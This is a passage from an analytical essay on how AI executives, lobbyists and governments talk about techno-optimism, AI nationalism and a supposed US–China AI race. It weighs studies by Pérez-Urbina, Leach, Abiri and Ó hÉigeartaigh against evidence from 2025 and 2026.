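| Vinod Khosla, investor | 2017 and 2024 | Close to neutral, then strongly favourable |
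| Sundar Pichai, Google | 2020 and 2025 | Slightly opposed, then strongly favourable |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | 2023 and 2024 | More opposed in the second text |
| Hemant Taneja, investor | 2018 and 2022 | Almost evenly divided in the second text |

Pérez-Urbina gave codes to individual sentences. Twelve codes mark beliefs that belong to the doctrine, each has an opposite for sentences that contradict it, and ten more describe how an author responds to worries about AI. A sentence can have several codes. His example, "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind", gets one for calling technology the driver of progress and another for promising a utopia. He counted the codes per 1,000 words, gave the most important ones double weight, and added them into a pro score and an anti score. From these he calculated two results for each text:

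Adherence = pro − anti

Balance = the smaller of pro and anti ÷ (pro + anti)

The paper scores an imaginary text of 2,000 words as an example. Six sentences call technology the driver of progress and four put efficiency first, which is three and two per 1,000 words. The first kind has double weight and the second has single weight, so together they contribute 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. The author's responses to critics add 2, for a pro score of 10. Sentences that contradict the doctrine contribute 1, and admissions of risk and non-technical remedies together add 4, for an anti score of 5. Adherence is therefore 10 − 5 = 5, and balance is 5 ÷ (10 + 5) = 0.33. Balance runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly divided one, so this author favours technology but gives the other side a fair amount of space.

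The weights affect the results a good deal. Suppose an executive adds two sentences to a 1,000-word essay, one admitting a risk and one proposing a technical safeguard. Adherence rises by about 1, because the admission subtracts 1 and the safeguard adds 2. If the second sentence proposed a law instead, adherence would fall by about 3. The weights make sense in a study of faith in technology, but an engineer who is very worried about AI and believes in technical safeguards could score about the same as an enthusiast.

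Andreessen and Amodei are at opposite ends of the range. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* acknowledges no concerns, while Amodei's remarks to the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, lean heavily toward them. A year later, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* combined very high hopes with political remedies. Pérez-Urbina calls this mixture "Benign Techno-Optimism", though he suspects it could also be a more sophisticated way of keeping the industry in charge of its own oversight. Ten of the 14 texts both promise something close to a utopia and present technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. Thirteen admit risks, but they always go on to justify them, play them down or offer a fix.

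### Did ChatGPT change what they wrote?

Pérez-Urbina reports that most authors became more enthusiastic about technology over time and that opinions polarised after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. He attributes the change to technical breakthroughs, commercial competition, rivalry with China and a reaction against the safety warnings of early 2023.

The evidence for a change after ChatGPT's launch is weaker than it sounds. Only Khosla and Pichai have one text from before the launch and one from after it. Both became much more enthusiastic, but two people are too few to show a trend. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their second text, but if each had been equally likely to go up or down, at least five would have gone up about 23% of the time. Four of the five texts with the most quasi-religious confidence appeared after the launch, but so did ten of all 14 texts, so one would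 expect three or four of the five to be from that period anyway.

Pérez-Urbina acknowledges that differences between an author's two texts may also reflect the occasion. Amodei was explaining a safety policy to governments in 2023 and imagining the end of disease in 2024, so his views on technology probably changed less than his scores did.

Pérez-Urbina is less convincing about the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a pause in AI training. Of his 19 executives and investors, only Musk signed it, and Pérez-Urbina takes this as a sign that the other 18 disagreed with the prevailing concern about safety. Altman didn't sign, yet two months later he asked the Senate for an agency that could refuse to license a dangerous model.

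None of the codes concerns a country, which is the study's main limit for research on nationalism. Altman's Washington Post article on "democratic AI" has a lower adherence score than *The Intelligence Age*, the essay about prosperity that he published two months later, so in his case at least, the more nationalist text was less utopian. The study includes nothing by Musk or Hassabis because neither had published an eligible text when Pérez-Urbina collected the texts in March 2025. It also leaves out Liang and Mensch because he chose companies by market share, and all of those he chose were American or American-owned.

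### Witnesses before the Senate

Leach analysed all six hearings on the oversight of AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them by theme and noted the assumptions they shared. She found that industry witnesses repeatedly expressed three ideas, which senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and what she calls AI nationalism.

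Leach uses that term more loosely than Hogarth did. She means the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. She applies it to claims about how an American government should regulate as well as claims about rivalry with other countries.

William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, and Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects faked media, both favored policies that suited their industry and presented them as American. Dally told senators to weigh national security and the abuse of technology against "preserving the U.S. lead". Gupta warned against copying China's state-driven approach to regulation, which he contrasted with America's traditional reliance on markets.

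Other examples are much weaker. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than of the technology itself. Altman asked Congress not to hold back small companies, open-source developers and researchers. Neither mentioned the nation in the words Leach quotes. Leach links Altman's concern for small business to the American dream, but a French or Indian executive could have made the same request.

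Leach thinks industry witnesses laid out the nationalist argument and senators then adopted it, but her own examples don't establish that order. Senator Chris Coons said at the first hearing that he wanted AI to strengthen democracy and open markets, in contrast to AI that reinforced the values of the Chinese Communist Party. Leach assigns Dally's remark to the first hearing, but according to her list of witnesses he didn't testify until the third. Gupta spoke at the fifth. Some senators may have held these views already, and executives may have been telling them what they wanted to hear.

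Only two of the 21 witnesses, Altman and Amodei, ran a frontier AI company. Leach doesn't quote Amodei on nationalism, but Amodei used stronger national language than Dally did in the same hearings. In his written testimony from July 2023, he warned of grave threats to American security within two or three years. He also wrote that if the United States paused AI development, it would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Abiri (2025) quotes both passages in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

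### What companies told the White House

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University and is affiliated with Yale, examined what companies submitted in March 2025 when the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. He found national security language in the submissions of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon. Google wrote that policy decisions would settle a "global AI competition" and wanted federal rules to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic supported strengthening "America's dominance" and warned that developers might move abroad if they couldn't get enough electricity. Amazon said open markets served national security best.

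Companies answering a government that had announced a goal of AI dominance would naturally repeat its vocabulary, so the shared language is weak evidence of what their leaders believe. Their differing requests are more informative. OpenAI and Google wanted relief from state laws. Anthropic also asked Washington to remove barriers to deploying AI quickly, but it wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful model rapidly, which would mean more oversight. The national argument was therefore used to support both less regulation and more oversight, as it later was in the 2026 elections.

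Abiri focuses mainly on how the argument is used to oppose regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that a month of extra speed does more for national security than any safety rule. He says this view depends on three assumptions: that a country can turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, that safety rules slow companies down significantly, and that arriving first brings more security than hasty development takes away.

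His evidence is strongest against the first assumption. On a popular website where users compare chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Ideas spread through published research, open models and people changing jobs.

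Those figures make the two countries look closer than they were. Once models answer most of a test correctly, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one model is much better at harder work. Anthropic's May 2026 estimate that American models were at least several months ahead is probably more accurate. But a lead of several months is much shorter than the one deregulation is supposed to produce.

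Abiri is less persuasive about the second assumption. He argues that good rules often help innovation, and cites environmental standards that helped create electric car makers such as Tesla and BYD. Those standards created demand for a particular kind of car, whereas a compulsory safety test doesn't create demand for AI in the same way, although it might reassure nervous customers. Some precautions are expensive, as OpenAI found when it added monitoring in August 2026.

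This claim is also in tension with his title, which compares AI policy to the nuclear standoff. If good rules don't slow a country down, it can adopt them without its rival's agreement. A standoff arises only if regulation does slow countries down, or if their leaders wrongly think it does. Abiri's account of company lobbying suggests that the leaders are mistaken, in which case better evidence about whether regulation slows countries down could do as much good as a treaty.

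His argument about the third assumption is stronger. A country that removes its safeguards to move faster also makes it easier for criminals and foreign governments to misuse its models, and winning the race won't protect it if its developers lose control of one. When several governments drop their safeguards for speed, each ends up less safe than if all had kept them. A May 2026 Lawfare article adds that military competition in AI has no finish line. Rivals quickly copy the leader, so the leader's haste can also speed them up.

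### Some of the competition is real

The best reply to Abiri is that China does compete with the United States in AI, and calmer language from Washington wouldn't change that. Abiri supplies much of the evidence. President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology. Gao Wen, a Chinese computer scientist, called the technology a commanding height in the competition between major powers in an article in the party newspaper. Chinese regulators also dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI.

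Even a short lead could matter to a country under those conditions. If American companies have a powerful hacking model six months before anyone else, they can use it to find and fix weaknesses in American software before an enemy exploits them. A law that delayed the model by six months would remove that advantage.

This reply justifies wanting a lead, but not removing every rule that might reduce it. A 30-day test, like a short pause, would use up little of a six-month lead, and it may catch a defect that would harm the country's own hospitals and banks. Chinese companies also still have to register their algorithms and undergo security assessments, so an American safety law would not burden only American companies. The reply is strongest against a long pause by one country alone, which Abiri does not propose.

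### The race as a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that the supposed race between the United States and China to build AGI is largely a fiction. In a 2025 paper, he called it "the most dangerous fiction". In an article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke wrote that American companies were racing each other to AGI and using the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. They said that most influential advisers to China's leaders doubted AGI was imminent, and that Beijing cared more about spreading existing AI through the economy. They accepted that some rivalry between the two countries was inevitable.

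Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article by one of his co-authors, traces the history of the story. American fears began with China's AI plan of 2017. That year, according to the New Yorker, Altman warned intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. The account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, Altman was citing a Chinese threat to ask for public money seven years before he published his case for democratic AI.

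Transformer lists many later uses of the story. In 2024, a website paid for by Andreessen's firm warned Californians that the safety bill SB 1047 would let China take the lead. In 2025, a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission for the AI Action Plan, including in every proposal.

Self-interest doesn't explain all of this. Under President Biden, some of the strongest supporters of chip controls were researchers who feared an AI catastrophe, and a foundation concerned with such risks paid for some of their work. The same foundation pays for most of Transformer, as the article discloses. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in 2021 and 2022, a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to a worry about China. The officials who adopted this mistaken story had little to gain from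 it commercially and may have spread it sincerely.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier work was also more cautious about calling the race a fiction. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race could lead developers to cut corners on safety, but said it also reflected real changes in strategy, including China's ambitious plans. He still takes part of the race argument seriously. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) quote him as saying it is plausible that AI will one day let whoever is ahead keep the lead indefinitely. Amodei's strategy depends on that possibility. If it is realistic, an American official could worry about what would happen if China started racing, even if it isn't racing today.

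### What China did in 2026

If China were racing to AGI, its government would probably name AGI as an urgent goal, gather scarce chips in one or two laboratories and pay for enormous training runs. By that standard, the public evidence from 2026 mostly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim. China's five-year plan, released in March, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Its main plan for AI adoption doesn't mention AGI. Transformer reports no concerted effort to centralise computing power.

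*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly concluded in October that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". This isn't fully independent confirmation, since two of the paper's three authors had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* that no such race had begun. The paper quotes much more urgent language from Americans. Trump declared that whoever wins AI wins, and Zuckerberg, in an August essay, supported measures to "slow geopolitical rivals".

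Some evidence points the other way. Liang believes in AGI and Alibaba's chief executive has made it his company's main objective, so at least some Chinese companies want to build it, even if the state is not directing them. Beijing has also made AI staff ask permission to travel, proposed export controls on large language models and invested in DeepSeek through a national fund. These measures show that the government regards AI as a strategic asset, but they would make sense for any valuable industry, even if the government does not believe that one AI system will decide who dominates the world.

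Public documents are also better evidence about the US government than about China's. Abiri notes that China's internal debates are closed, so scholars must rely on official messages and rule changes. A published plan for economic growth doesn't rule out the secret military project that Amodei fears, although China's shortage of advanced chips would make such a project difficult.

The claim that the race story comes mainly from the West therefore holds for AGI but not for AI in general. Chinese leaders also talk of strategic competition, but seldom describe a single finish line after which the winner rules. Graylin takes a similar middle position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He accepts that the competition and its risks are real, but thinks Washington has an incomplete picture of them.

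If American leaders keep believing that they are in an AI race with China, China may start racing too. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American technology controls provoke Chinese retaliation and each side becomes more aggressive. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, one Chinese participant complained that the American plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. The American belief in a race may have pushed some Chinese officials towards racing, but neither government had ruled out cooperation by the spring of 2026, when the two were considering official talks on AI.

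### What founders tell pollsters

People have less at stake when they answer a survey than when they address speeches or submissions to people they want something from. In 2019, the political scientists David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra published the largest political survey of American technology entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs were liberal on redistribution and social questions and favoured openness to the rest of the world, but were conservative about regulating business, a combination that was rare among other wealthy Americans.

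The views found in the survey of technology entrepreneurs closely resemble Altman's 2017 platform, which included higher taxes and a basic income. The survey also suggests that founders' dislike of regulation is older than the AI race. Many already wanted less regulation while holding views closer to the opposite of nationalism. At least some executives who later said that regulation would help China win were giving a new reason for an old preference. But the survey was done before ChatGPT and covered technology entrepreneurs in general, so it doesn't measure what the few people who run frontier companies think now.

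Later donations are a poor substitute for a new survey. Trump's 2025 inauguration fund raised a record $239 million. According to Transformer, Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million, as did Altman and Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, Karp wanted the United States to dominate AI, and Altman had once called Trump a threat to the country. Donors with such different aims are unlikely to have all chosen the same sum out of conviction, so the gifts look more like a standard price for goodwill. AI leaders spent much larger and more varied sums on the 2026 elections, and those are better evidence of what each donor wanted.
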